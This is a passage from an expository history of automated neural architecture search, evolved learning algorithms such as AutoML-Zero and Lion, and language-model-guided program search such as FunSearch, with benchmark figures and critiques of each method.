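$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log P(a_t \mid a_{t-1},\ldots,a_1;\theta)\,(R_k - b)$$

Here m is the number of networks in a batch, T is the number of choices that define a network, a_t is choice number t, R_k is the reward of network k, and b is a running average of past rewards. If a network's reward is above the average, all the choices that produced it become more likely, and if it is below, they become less likely. A bad choice in a good network also gets credit, as in Turing's scheme with the pleasure signal, so the controller needs many networks to identify which choices helped. Zoph and Le also cubed the accuracy to get the reward, which strengthens the signal by widening the gap between 94% and 95% from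 1 point to 2.7.

The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, says the search took two weeks, or 11,200 GPU-days. A paper published after the search by Zoph, Le and others says it took 28 days, which would be 22,400 GPU-days.

The best network misclassified 3.65% of the test images, slightly more than the 3.46% for the best human design in Zoph and Le's comparison, a version of DenseNet with about two-thirds as many weights. The simplest form of the search produced a network with an error of 5.5%. For the 3.65% network, Zoph and Le themselves fixed the positions of two layers that shrink the image, added more filters afterwards and tuned the training settings with a small grid search.

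Zoph and Le had clearer success with language. Their controller designed a cell for a recurrent network, which processes text one word at a time and keeps a memory of earlier words. The network reached a perplexity of 62.4 on a standard test, meaning that it was about as uncertain of the next word as if it were choosing among 62 equally likely ones. The previous record was 3.6 higher. The controller also did better than random search in this experiment.

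### Evolution with 250 workers

Zoph and Le's search started from networks with several layers. Real, Moore and colleagues, also at Google, wanted to leave fewer decisions to the experimenter. In *Large-Scale Evolution of Image Classifiers* (2017), their evolutionary algorithm started with 1,000 single-layer networks without convolutions, all of which performed very badly.

Each of 250 workers repeatedly drew two networks at random from the population and deleted the one with the lower validation accuracy. The worker then copied the other network, mutated the copy, trained it briefly and added it to the population. A mutation could insert or remove a convolution, change a filter's size, add a skip connection or alter the learning rate. Real and colleagues chose these changes because a human designer might make them. The copy could keep the original's trained weights wherever they still fitted.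 One mutation left the network unchanged and only gave it more training.

A typical run produced a network with 94.1% accuracy, and the best network across all runs reached 94.6%. A run lasted about 11 days, so it used roughly 2,700 GPU-days if each worker had one GPU.

Real and colleagues also listed the human designs that their search could have reached, which few other papers did. One of these, a Wide ResNet, had 96.0% accuracy, so the search space contained a much better network than any that evolution found. What evolution found is still striking for a search that began with almost nothing, and it is good evidence that Minsky's mesas were not a serious obstacle here. Most networks between the single layer and the final design must have worked a little better than their parents.

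### AmoebaNet and the removal of the oldest

*Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017) reduced the computation needed for the search by having a controller design only two small modules, called cells, which took about 50 choices. One kind of cell keeps the size of the image and the other reduces it. People decided how to stack copies of the cells into a complete network. The search used a short stack on CIFAR-10, and the cells it found were then used in a taller and wider stack for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The resulting network was called NASNet, and the search took about 2,000 GPU-days.

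Real and three colleagues used almost the same search space for *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (2018), but replaced the controller with evolution:

1. Create 100 random architectures, train each one briefly and record its validation accuracy.
2. Draw 25 members of the population at random and take the most accurate as the parent.
3. Copy the parent and make one small change, such as replacing an operation or connecting it to a different input.
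4. Train the child from scratch, score it and add it to the population.
5. Remove the oldest member, however good it is.
6. Repeat from step 2 until about 20,000 architectures have been trained.

Step 5, which removes the oldest member, is the new part, and it reduces the effect of luck on the search. The same architecture can score differently in two training runs because the starting weights are random. If the search removed the worst member instead, a mediocre network with one lucky score could stay for the whole run and keep producing children. Under step 5, an architecture persists only through descendants that also score well when trained from scratch.

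The search ran on 450 graphics processors for seven days, or 3,150 GPU-days. The best-known network it found, AmoebaNet-A, had an error of 3.34% on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.41% for a NASNet of about the same size. On ImageNet, a version with 87 million weights reached 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.7% for NASNet. A version with 469 million weights reached 83.9%, a record at the time.

Most of that record came from making the network bigger. At equal size, the gain over NASNet was 0.1 percentage points, whereas randomly disabling paths through the network during training, a technique used for both, added 0.3 points. The direct comparison of search methods in the same space was more useful. Evolution and reinforcement learning produced about equally good results, but evolution reached them sooner, and both beat random search.

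### Sharing the weights

Nearly all the computation in these searches went into training networks whose weights were then thrown away. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, avoided this by using one large network that contains every candidate as a part. Candidates that use the same operation in the same place share its weights.

Their method, ENAS, alternates between training the shared weights and updating the controller. It trains the weights on small batches of images, using a different candidate from the controller for each batch. To update the controller, it scores some candidates with the current shared weights instead of training each one separately. The search took about half a GPU-day.

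Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, removed the controller as well. Where other methods choose one operation for each connection in a cell, DARTS uses all of them at once and takes a weighted average:

$$\bar o(x) = \sum_{o} \frac{e^{\alpha_o}}{\sum_{o'} e^{\alpha_{o'}}}\; o(x)$$

Here o(x) is the output of operation o for input x, and the number α_o controls that operation's share. The architecture now varies smoothly, so gradient descent can optimize it. DARTS alternates between adjusting the network's weights on the training images and adjusting the α values on the validation images. At the end it keeps the operations with the largest shares. The search took about four GPU-days.

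The next table compares the methods on CIFAR-10. Some of the later results used cutout, a training trick that hides a random square of each image, so the table lists errors with and without it in separate columns.

| Search | Error without cutout | Error with cutout | GPU-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 3.65% | – | 11,200 or 22,400 |
| Real and colleagues | 5.4% | – | about 2,700 |
| NASNet-A | 3.41% | 2.65% | about 2,000 |
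| AmoebaNet-A | 3.34% | – | 3,150 |
| ENAS | 3.54% | 2.89% | 0.5 |
| DARTS | – | 2.76% | 4 |

The computation needed for a search fell by a factor of several thousand, while the networks' error rates stayed about the same. However, the faster methods measured each candidate's quality less accurately. Because candidates shared weights, a candidate's score depended partly on how well it worked with weights tuned for others. Yu, Sciuto and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Search Phase of Neural Architecture Search*, trained candidates separately and found that the ranking under shared weights did not reflect their true quality.

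DARTS has its own bias. Suppose three operations have α values of 1, 0.8 and 0, which give them shares of 46%, 37% and 17%. Keeping only the first discards operations that supplied more than half the output and leaves a network that the search never tested. DARTS also tends to favour skip connections, which pass their input along unchanged. Their shares grow quickly because they make a large network easier to train early on, but a network made mostly of them can't compute much. In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2020) found that DARTS produced such degenerate cells in several search spaces and on several data sets.

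### The random search test

By 2019 there were hundreds of papers on architecture search, and their results were hard to compare because they used different search spaces and training procedures. Li and Talwalkar applied random search, the baseline Bergstra and Bengio had recommended, in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (2019).

Li and Talwalkar kept the DARTS search space and the shared weights but replaced the search method with random sampling. Their program trained the shared weights on randomly drawn architectures, then drew more at random and chose the best. The final networks had an average error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10, close to the 2.76% that DARTS had reported. On the language test that Zoph and Le had used, random search did slightly better than DARTS, with a perplexity of 55.5 against 55.7. They also found that none of 12 recent papers from leading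 conferences gave everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

The DARTS paper had already reported an error of 3.29% for a random baseline, only half a point worse than the cell found by its search. Adding cutout to NASNet made a larger difference, 0.76 points.

In *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2020) tested eight search methods on five data sets and compared each with randomly drawn architectures from the same space, trained in the same way. Many of the methods barely beat the average random draw. In the DARTS space, the training method affected accuracy more than the choice of architecture did. When the group trained more than 200 random architectures from that space with the full set of training tricks, the average accuracy was about 97%, with a standard deviation of only about 0.2 points.

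So people had done much of the designing when they defined the search space. They had chosen operations that were known to work, grouped them into cells and stacked the cells in a sensible order, so a network drawn at random from the space was unlikely to be bad. By contrast, the starting networks in the space that Real and colleagues searched in 2017 were nearly useless, and selection had to improve them far more.

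Searching for architectures can still be useful. In *NAS-Bench-101*, Ying, Klein and colleagues (2019) made a fairer test of search methods possible by training all 423,624 architectures in a small search space. They trained each one three times at each of four lengths of training, about five million runs in all. Other researchers could then look up a network's accuracy in a table instead of training it, and repeat a search hundreds of times on an ordinary computer.

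In this benchmark, regularised evolution and two methods based on statistical models began to beat random search after about 25 architectures. They reached random search's final result about five times faster and then kept improving, though the further gain in accuracy was small. The speedup is useful when each trial takes hours of computing, but it applies only within a search space that people have already designed.

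### What was deployed

Most of the automated searches that produced widely used designs had a second goal besides accuracy. A person can guess fairly well which network will be accurate, but it is much harder to guess which will be both accurate and fast on a particular phone.

For EfficientNet (2019), Tan and Le searched for a small network with a high value of

$$\text{accuracy} \times \left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{target}}\right)^{-0.07}$$

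Under this scoring rule, a network that needs twice as much arithmetic must be about 5% more accurate to score the same, for example 80% instead of 76.2%. The search chose among variations on a block that people had designed for an earlier phone network. Tan and Le then enlarged the resulting network using a rule they devised, which increases depth, width and image size in fixed proportions. The largest version matched the ImageNet accuracy of a 557-million-weight AmoebaNet with about an eighth as many weights.

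MobileNetV3 (2019), another Google design, used a similar search that accounted for speed on actual phones. An automatic procedure then trimmed the layers one by one, and engineers redesigned the slow layers at the beginning and end by hand. Both families became standard choices for recognising images with limited computing power. It is difficult to say how much of their success came from the search, because Google developed the search, the blocks and the enlarging rule together. Automated search seems to have worked best alongside other design methods, which is also how NASA's engineers had used it on their antenna.

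### The Transformer

Eight researchers, most of them at Google, designed the most influential architecture of the period, the Transformer, by hand. *Attention Is All You Need* introduced it in 2017, while other teams at Google were using evolutionary search to design image classifiers. The researchers designed the Transformer for translation, and nearly all later language models are based on it. Its main operation, attention, lets the network compare each word with every other word and combine information from the most relevant ones. Earlier language networks had to pass information from word to word.

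Zoph and Le's language search could not have found the Transformer, even with unlimited computing, because every candidate was a recurrent cell, which calculates a new memory from the current word and the previous memory. The controller could rearrange the additions and multiplications inside the cell, but it could not remove the recurrence, which the Transformer does without. Zoph and Le had built a form of attention into the controller to choose skip connections, but they had not included attention among the operations available to the networks it designed.

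The comparison is a little unfair to automated search, because hundreds of researchers were looking for better language networks in those years, attention had been used for translation since 2014, and GPU-days don't measure human effort. Later searches that started from the Transformer found useful changes to it. Still, the episode shows how much a search's results depend on the person who writes the representation, as they did with Lenat's heuristics.

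Recent assessments describe architecture search as effective but still limited to the search spaces people design. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) says that searched architectures are routinely competitive with hand-designed ones on benchmarks and that searching takes orders of magnitude less compute than it once did. Being competitive on benchmarks is a modest claim, given the random search tests. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) says that existing methods search their spaces efficiently, but that fixed building blocks and connection rules substantially restrict what they can find. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Guided Evolutionary Discovery of Native Neural Architectures*, similarly note that someone must redesign the representation before a search can find a mechanism outside the space.

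These papers all propose replacements for or extensions to the older methods, which is a reason to stress those methods' limits, but the history supports the criticism. One response is to let a language model write the architecture as ordinary program code, with no list of permitted parts. Yu, Jiu and colleagues (2026), in *EvoTreeNAD*, report a CIFAR-10 error of 2.05% with this approach. AmoebaNet's relatives were already below 3% in 2018, so the benchmark leaves little room to show whether the greater freedom helps.

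## 2016–2025: automated search for learning algorithms

Architecture searches such as Zoph and Le's changed the structure of a network, but every candidate learned by a rule that people had written. From about 2016, several groups, most of them at Google, began to search over the function inside each unit, the rule that updates the weights, and in one case the entire learning program, all of which earlier searches had held fixed.

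A learning rule is harder to score than a structure because it is of little use unless it also works for networks and data that the search never tried. An image classifier, by contrast, only has to do well on one kind of image.

### Swish and the searched Transformers

The smallest of these parts is the function inside each unit, known as the activation function. The usual choice was ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. In *Searching for Activation Functions* (2017), Ramachandran, Zoph and Le combined elementary operations into candidate functions and scored each by training a small network with it on CIFAR-10. Their best result was Swish:

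$$f(x) = \frac{x}{1+e^{-\beta x}}$$

With β = 1, Swish turns 2 into 1.76 and −1 into −0.27. Replacing ReLU with Swish raised the ImageNet accuracy of a small NASNet by 0.9 percentage points. The search was partly a rediscovery, since other researchers had already designed the β = 1 version by hand. Meta's Llama language models still use Swish as part of SwiGLU, which combines it with a gate that Noam Shazeer added by hand.

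*The Evolved Transformer* (2019), by So, Liang and Le, started an evolutionary search from the Transformer. To save computing, they trained each candidate briefly and continued training only those that scored above a threshold based on earlier candidates' scores. The resulting model matched the translation quality of the original large Transformer with 37.6% fewer weights. For *Primer* (2021), So and others searched over the lower-level operations that make up a Transformer language model. They traced most of the gain to two changes, squaring the output of ReLU and adding a small convolution inside attention. At 500 million weights, they reported a fourfold reduction in the computing needed for training.

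Neither design replaced the Transformer. Narang and others tested many published modifications in 2021, including the Evolved Transformer, and found that most gave no meaningful improvement. Some later models, including NVIDIA's Nemotron-4, did adopt squared ReLU on its own.

### AutoML-Zero

Esteban Real's group, which had produced AmoebaNet, then tried to remove almost everything that people usually supply. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched for complete learning algorithms built from 65 operations of roughly high-school level, such as adding, multiplying, taking a sine or drawing a random number, applied to single numbers, vectors and matrices. The building blocks included no layers, gradients or neural networks.

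Each candidate has three functions. Setup runs once and prepares the memory, Predict reads an example and writes an answer, and Learn sees the correct answer and may change the memory. A program for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of the inputs, could look like this:

```
Setup:    s2 = 0.1            learning rate
Predict:  s1 = dot(v1, v0)    weights times inputs
Learn:    s3 = s0 - s1        correct answer minus prediction
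          s3 = s2 * s3        scaled by the learning rate
          v2 = s3 * v0        change for each weight
          v1 = v1 + v2        new weights
```

Here v0 holds the inputs, v1 the weights and s0 the correct answer. The evaluator sets all memory to zero, runs Setup, and then runs Predict and Learn in turn on each training example. It then runs only Predict on new examples to measure the error. The fitness is the median result over several tasks.

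The search used the same evolutionary loop as AmoebaNet, which removes the oldest member of the population. The populations began with empty programs. A mutation could insert or delete an instruction, change one of its arguments, or replace all the instructions in one function with random ones.

Good programs are extremely rare in this space. To measure how rare, Real and colleagues made the problem easier by allowing only the operations a known solution needs and fixing each function at the right length. Even so, only about one random program in 10 million did better than a hand-written linear regression, and only about one in a trillion did so on the hardest task of this simple kind.

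The listing shows part of the reason. Without its last line, the weights stay at zero and the other five lines achieve nothing. This is Minsky's problem of instructions that depend on one another. Evolution was only five times as efficient as random search on linear regression, but its advantage grew as the tasks got harder, and random search found no solution once the data were no longer linear. In the architecture searches, random search was often nearly as good as evolution because good designs were more common in those spaces. Zhao and colleagues write that finer building blocks expose more choices but can make useful designs harder to find.

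Speed partly made up for how rare good programs were. Because the tasks were tiny, one processor core could process 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. The search also recorded each program's predictions after a few steps, and if a new program's predictions matched an earlier one's, it reused the earlier score. The largest experiments used 10,000 processes. At the lower speed, that many cores would process about 9 trillion programs in five days, compared with 20,000 architectures for AmoebaNet.

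### What AutoML-Zero rediscovered

In one experiment, the correct answers came from a small "teacher" network with random weights. When the search used a single teacher, the evolved program contained that teacher's weights and scored well without learning anything. This shortcut failed when the search used many teachers, up to 100, and evolution produced a two-layer network that learned by backpropagation. The program only approximated the update for second-layer weights. Exact gradient descent multiplies the error by the output of the first-layer unit feeding the weight, while the evolved program multiplied it by 1 if that unit was active and by 0 if it wasn't.

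The main experiments used pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, such as cats against lorries, with each image reduced to between 8 and 256 numbers. Half of the processes searched on handwritten digits instead, for variety. In 13 of 20 runs, the evolved program beat a two-layer network trained by gradient descent on pairs of classes that the search had not used. Real and colleagues then tested the best program on full-size images, after tuning its constants by random search. They gave the hand-designed baselines as much computing for tuning as the evolved program had used for discovery and tuning together:

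| Algorithm | Accuracy on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 77.65% |
| Two-layer neural network | 82.22% |
| Best evolved program | 84.06% |

The best program added noise to its inputs, multiplied pairs of inputs together, and scaled each gradient to a standard length. It also kept a running total of its weights throughout training and used the total for testing, which has the same effect as averaging them. It swapped in the total at the end of Predict and restored the current weights at the start of Learn. The evaluator never calls Learn during testing, so the total stayed in place. Researchers already knew versions of all these techniques.

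Three further experiments, which started from the rediscovered network to save time, checked whether such techniques appear because a task calls for them:

| Change to the task | What evolved | With the change | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 training examples instead of 800 | Noise inside the network | 8 of 30 runs | 0 of 30 |
| 10 passes through the examples instead of 100 | A learning rate that shrinks over time | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
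| Ten classes instead of two | A learning rate calculated from the average weight | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The first two are standard remedies for too little data and too little time. Real and colleagues could not explain the third. The control runs link the techniques to the conditions, which makes this better evidence than a list of rediscoveries alone.

The evolved programs were still far from useful. Architecture searches had already passed 97% accuracy on all ten CIFAR-10 classes, a harder task than telling two apart. Those searches used convolutions, which AutoML-Zero's search space couldn't express. Its programs also handled one example at a time and had no loops, so evolution would have had to find each extra layer separately. People then had to tidy the code, work out what it did and repair accidental dependencies. For instance, a program might use the product of two vectors as its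 learning rate because it happened to have a suitable value on the search tasks.

### How the Lion search worked

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, applied the same kind of search to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. The standard choice, AdamW, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares, and divides the first by the square root of the second. The result is close to 1 or −1 if the gradients are steady, whatever their size, and close to zero if they keep changing sign. AdamW also applies weight decay, shrinking every weight slightly at each step.

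The candidates were short programs built from 45 mathematical functions. The first population was 1,000 copies of AdamW, so evolution began from a good design. A baseline that drew over 2 million random programs found nothing close to AdamW. Evolution also clearly beat a search that only tuned AdamW's constants, even though both baselines in that comparison used four times as much computation.

For speed, each program trained a small network for up to 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU chips. A search produced 200,000 to 300,000 programs but had to run only about a tenth of them, because the rest were equivalent to programs it had already tested. The whole effort took about 3,000 TPU-days.

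The real training jobs could be more than 10,000 times larger than these tests, and many programs that did well on the small networks did worse on bigger ones. Chen and colleagues therefore retested promising programs on tasks about 10 and then 100 times larger, and dropped those that failed to beat the baseline.

They then simplified the chosen program. Software removed the statements that had no effect on the output. By the end of a search, these made up about 70% of a typical program. People removed an arcsine and a limit on the gradient, neither of which affected the results, and a hyperbolic cosine whose value the next step overwrote. Three more lines calculated m/√(m²), which is the sign of m.

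The last simplification merged two averages. The program first set m to 0.1g + 0.9v, where g is the gradient and v a stored value, and then set v to −0.1g + 1.1m. Substituting the first into the second gives

$$v_{\text{new}} = -0.1g + 1.1\,(0.1g + 0.9v) = 0.01g + 0.99v$$

so a single average with a factor of 0.99 does the same job. The evolved constants were actually 0.899 and 1.109, which give 0.997. The rounding therefore shortened the rule's memory from over 300 steps to about 100, so even this number owes something to people.

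### One step of Lion

The finished rule, called Lion, has three lines:

$$u = \operatorname{sign}(\beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g)$$
$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta(u + \lambda\theta)$$
$$m \leftarrow \beta_2 m + (1-\beta_2)g$$

- θ is a weight, and g is the gradient of the error with respect to it.
- m, the momentum, is a running average of past gradients.
- u is the direction of the step, +1 or −1 (or 0 if the sum is exactly zero).
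- η is the learning rate, and λ is the strength of the weight decay.
- β₁ and β₂ set how much the old momentum counts in the step and in the new average. Their defaults are 0.9 and 0.99.

Suppose θ = 0.5, m = 0.02, g = −0.3, η = 0.0001 and λ = 1. The first line gives 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × (−0.3) = −0.012, so u = −1. The weight becomes 0.5 − 0.0001 × (−1 + 0.5) = 0.50005, and the momentum becomes 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × (−0.3) = 0.0168. A gradient of −300 would have moved the weight by the same amount. The gradient reversed the direction of this step, but the momentum is still positive, so the weight will go back down if the next gradient is close to zero.

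Earlier optimizers, notably signSGD (2018), had also used the sign of the gradient. The evolutionary search added two different averages of the gradient, one for the step and a slower one for the memory. When Chen and colleagues used a single average instead, a small image model's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 79.5% to 78.2%, below the 78.9% it reached with AdamW.

In *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), a separate evolutionary search also found updates that use the sign, though they kept some of Adam's scaling. This is only mild support for the idea, because the search scored candidates on training runs of 500 steps.

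### Lion, AdamW and Muon

Chen and colleagues reported that Lion raised the ImageNet accuracy of one vision Transformer from 75.5% to 77.4% and cut the computing needed to train some image models by a factor of up to five. Lion needs less memory because it stores one running average per weight instead of two. Google deployed it in a system that predicts clicks on search advertisements. On two small collections of text, it trained language models 1.5 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. But on a much larger collection, with models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights, the error in predicting text was no lower than with the older optimiser Adafactor, although average scores on other language tasks were slightly higher.

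Two independent benchmarks from 2025 came closer to that last result than to the headline gains. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned eleven optimisers separately on language models. Lion ranged from 5% slower than AdamW to slightly faster, but it fell further behind as the models grew. They also found that many papers on new optimisers had compared them with a poorly tuned AdamW. Changing AdamW's learning rate alone could make training up to twice as fast, as large a gain as many of the new methods claimed.

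Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi trained about 2,900 models for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025). Lion did poorly when each step used a small batch of text. Gradients from small batches are noisy, and taking the sign turns even a tiny random gradient into a full step. With larger batches and a longer warm-up, during which the learning rate rises gradually, Lion beat AdamW on a model with 124 million weights. At 720 million weights it fell behind again, even with large batches. Neither benchmark repeated the image experiments, where Lion's gains had been clearest.

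The strongest new competitor to AdamW came from people. Keller Jordan and others introduced Muon in 2024. Lion gives every weight a step of the same size, whereas Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix and evens out the step across that matrix's independent directions. Suppose the momentum of a layer with two inputs is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

Lion replaces all four entries with 1. That changes how the layer responds to the sum of its inputs but does nothing to its response to their difference. Muon's step is approximately

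$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

which changes both responses equally.

Wen and colleagues found that, on small models, AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much text as the best matrix-based methods, including Muon, to reach the same error. At 1.2 billion weights it needed only about 1.1 times as much, and they forecast that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion. Semenov and colleagues ranked two other human-designed methods first, but found that a version of Muon with weight decay did consistently well.

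Results from 2026 mostly favour Muon. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon consistently beat AdamW on models with several billion weights, which counts against the forecast. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 trained their models with Muon. It also performed best overall in *Benchmarking Optimizers for MLPs in Tabular Deep Learning* (2026), which included Lion in its comparison. However, Muon's steps take longer to calculate. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), it won every comparison with equal data, but AdamW did better on small language models when both had equal time.

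The Lion search was unlikely to find anything like Muon. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their 45 functions could not express advanced methods such as Shampoo, the 2018 optimiser that began the line of work leading to Muon. For the same reason, Zoph and Le's controller could not have found the Transformer. Lion may still be useful as a component. *LionMuon* (2026) alternates Lion steps with Muon steps, which take more compute, and reports a lower error than either optimiser alone on two small models.

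### VeLO

Another approach replaces the optimiser's readable formula with a neural network that takes in gradients and outputs changes to the weights. Andrychowicz and others showed in 2016 that such a network can learn to do this from practice. The largest attempt was *VeLO* (2022), by Luke Metz and others at Google, which took about 4,000 TPU-months, some 40 times as many chip-days as the Lion search.

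Metz's group trained VeLO with a modern form of evolution strategies. They made small random changes to its weights, used each version to train a network on some task, and shifted VeLO's weights towards the changes that led to a lower error. Without any tuning, VeLO beat Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 tasks in a benchmark, and was more than four times as fast on about half of them.

Metz's group reported that VeLO did badly outside the range of its training, on models above about 500 million weights and on runs longer than about 200,000 steps. Large language models exceed at least the first limit many times over. Rezk and others tested VeLO independently in 2023 and found that it still had an important setting to tune for each problem, and that it was neither faster than competing optimisers nor reliably better in its final results. Lion can also fail on larger models, as the benchmarks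 show, but a person can read its three lines and guess why.

### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

Junhyuk Oh and others at Google DeepMind had more success with a learned rule in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, which *Nature* published in 2025. People had written the usual rules that a reinforcement learning program, called the agent, uses to adjust itself. Most of these rules have the agent predict its future reward and favour actions that turn out better than predicted.

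Oh's group designed an agent that chooses actions and also outputs two sets of predictions with no assigned meaning. A second neural network, the meta-network, takes a stretch of the agent's experience as input and produces targets for the actions and predictions. The agent adjusts itself towards those targets, so the meta-network is the learning rule.

To train the rule, the group ran many agents in many games at once and adjusted the meta-network in the direction

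$$\nabla_\eta J \approx E\left[\nabla_\eta \theta \; \nabla_\theta J(\theta)\right]$$

η stands for the weights of the meta-network, θ for the weights of an agent, J for the total reward the agent can expect, and E for the average over agents and games. The first factor gives how a change in the rule would have changed the agent's weights, traced back through its recent updates. The second gives the change in those weights that would earn more reward. The method applies gradient descent to the learning rule itself, without mutation or selection.

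Training on 57 Atari games produced the first rule, Disco57. Agents using it averaged a score of 13.86 on those games, counting only the middle half of the results and setting the human reference level at 1. This was higher than the score of any previously published rule, but results on games not used in training are better evidence. Disco57 beat all published methods on the 16 ProcGen games, and its result on the dungeon game NetHack would have placed third in a 2021 competition with more than 40 teams. A second rule, trained on ProcGen and a set of three-dimensional tasks as well as the Atari games, reached human level on the survival game Crafter.

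The researchers had still fixed much of the system in advance. They chose the agent's network, the form of its outputs, the way to measure the distance between those outputs and their targets, and the information the meta-network received. They also gave the agent a conventional prediction of the reward each action would bring, learned by a hand-written rule. To train the meta-network, they used actor-critic learning, an existing human-designed method, to estimate how to increase an agent's reward. Their choice of training games mattered too. A rule trained instead on 57 simple grid worlds did much worse on Atari.

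## 2022–2026: language models that propose the changes

GenProg and AutoML-Zero altered programs at random, and their designers could limit useless edits only by restricting which kinds were allowed. Without such restrictions, the number of possible edits becomes enormous, as *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) notes of searches that change code one character at a time.

A language model has learned from human code which pieces usually go together, so more of its edits run than those of earlier variation operators. When it changes one line, it also tends to change the lines that depend on that one.

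### Mutations learned from programmers

In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Lehman, Jain and colleagues mutated programs using a language model trained on code edits. Programmers on sites such as GitHub save each change with a short message describing it. The model learned to predict the change from the original file and the message, so a message could serve as an instruction to mutate the code. In the main experiment, 40% of the messages requested a change to a particular function, 30% requested a change to its parameters, and the rest requested a small change.

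To compare this operator with ordinary mutation, they put up to five bugs into a short function that checks whether the sum of four bits is odd. Four were misnamed variables, and the fifth was a division by 3 instead of 2. Each operator had to repair all the bugs in one step. The success rate of ordinary mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and it never fixed all five in 100,000 attempts. The language model fixed all five, and its success rate dropped only when the fifth bug, which was of a different kind, was added.

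Random edits should produce this exponential fall, because the probabilities of the separate repairs multiply, as in Campaigne's estimate for bigger jobs. A model that has learned how variable names work can treat four wrong names as one mistake. This partly solves Minsky's problem of instructions that depend on one another. The test overstates the model's ability a little, though, because this function is a textbook exercise and correct versions of it were probably in the training data.

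The main experiment used Python programs that drew two-dimensional walking robots for a simulator called Sodarace. The model had seen no such programs in training. Starting from one mediocre hand-written robot, the search produced hundreds of thousands of working ones.

It kept them in a MAP-Elites archive, a grid whose axes describe a candidate's traits, here the robot's height, width and mass. Each cell holds only the best candidate of its kind, in this case the robot that travels furthest, so a fast, squat robot can't displace a tall, light one. The search draws parents from the occupied cells, including those with slow robots. As with NEAT's species, the aim is to keep unusual designs long enough for them to lead to better ones.

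A language model can also do crossover. In *Language Model Crossover* (2023), the prompt contained up to three parent programs, and the model wrote a similar one. More parents generally gave better results. Nobody had to specify which branches or lines of one program could replace those of another.

### FunSearch

The robots were a demonstration of the method, but in late 2023 Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues applied a similar method to an open problem in mathematics using FunSearch, a system built at Google DeepMind. They described the work in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*.

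The problem concerns a grid with three positions, 0, 1 and 2, along each dimension. A cap set is a set of points in the grid with no three on a line, and lines may wrap around from one edge to the opposite edge. In two dimensions the grid has nine points, and the largest cap set has four. Mathematicians know the maximum size only up to six dimensions.

People wrote most of the program. It goes through the points in order of priority and adds each one to the set unless that would complete a line, so the result is always a valid cap set. The search could change only the function that assigns the priorities, which at first gave every point a priority of 0. Each version's score was the size of the set it produced.

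To make a new candidate, FunSearch put two earlier versions of the function in a prompt, with the worse one first as version 0 and the better one second as version 1. It then added the opening line of version 2 and let the language model write the rest. The evaluator ran the result and discarded it if it crashed, took too long or gave an invalid answer.

FunSearch divided its programs into islands, separate populations that evolved independently. From time to time it emptied the worse half of the islands and restarted each with a copy of one of the best programs from the better half. This lets good programs spread but keeps a lucky early one from taking over the whole population at once, the way one did in the hitchhiking that spoiled Holland's test of crossover.

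FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions; the previous record was 496. Anyone can check this with a computer, because each pair of points has exactly one third point that would complete a line. The computer only needs to confirm that none of the 130,816 pairs has its third point in the set.

The search drew about a million programs from the model, enough that the evaluator could discard nearly all of them. It typically used 15 copies of the model to write code and 150 processors to test it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose a fast model over a better one, and found that the exact choice did not matter much.

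Because the result was a short program, people could also learn from it. On a related problem, researchers noticed that an evolved function was highly symmetric in its coordinates. Restricting the search to symmetric functions then raised a lower bound on the growth rate of cap sets per dimension from 2.218 to about 2.220.

### AlphaTensor and AlphaDev

DeepMind had already found new algorithms without a language model. AlphaTensor, which Alhussein Fawzi and others presented in 2022, looked for ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers) using fewer multiplications. Every such method has the form

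$$AB = \sum_{s=1}^{r} L_s(A)\,R_s(B)\,P_s$$

Here L_s(A) is a weighted sum of the entries of A, R_s(B) is a weighted sum of the entries of B, and P_s is a fixed matrix that determines where their product goes in the result. The number of terms, r, is the number of multiplications. The school method needs 8 for two 2×2 matrices and 64 for two 4×4 matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7. A 4×4 matrix is also a 2×2 matrix of blocks, so using his method on the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49.

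AlphaTensor turned this into a single-player game. The starting position was a three-dimensional table of numbers representing the multiplication. Each move subtracted one term of the sum, and the game ended when every entry in the table was zero. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning suggested moves and estimated how many more were needed. For 4×4 matrices, AlphaTensor found a method that used 47 multiplications, but it works only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

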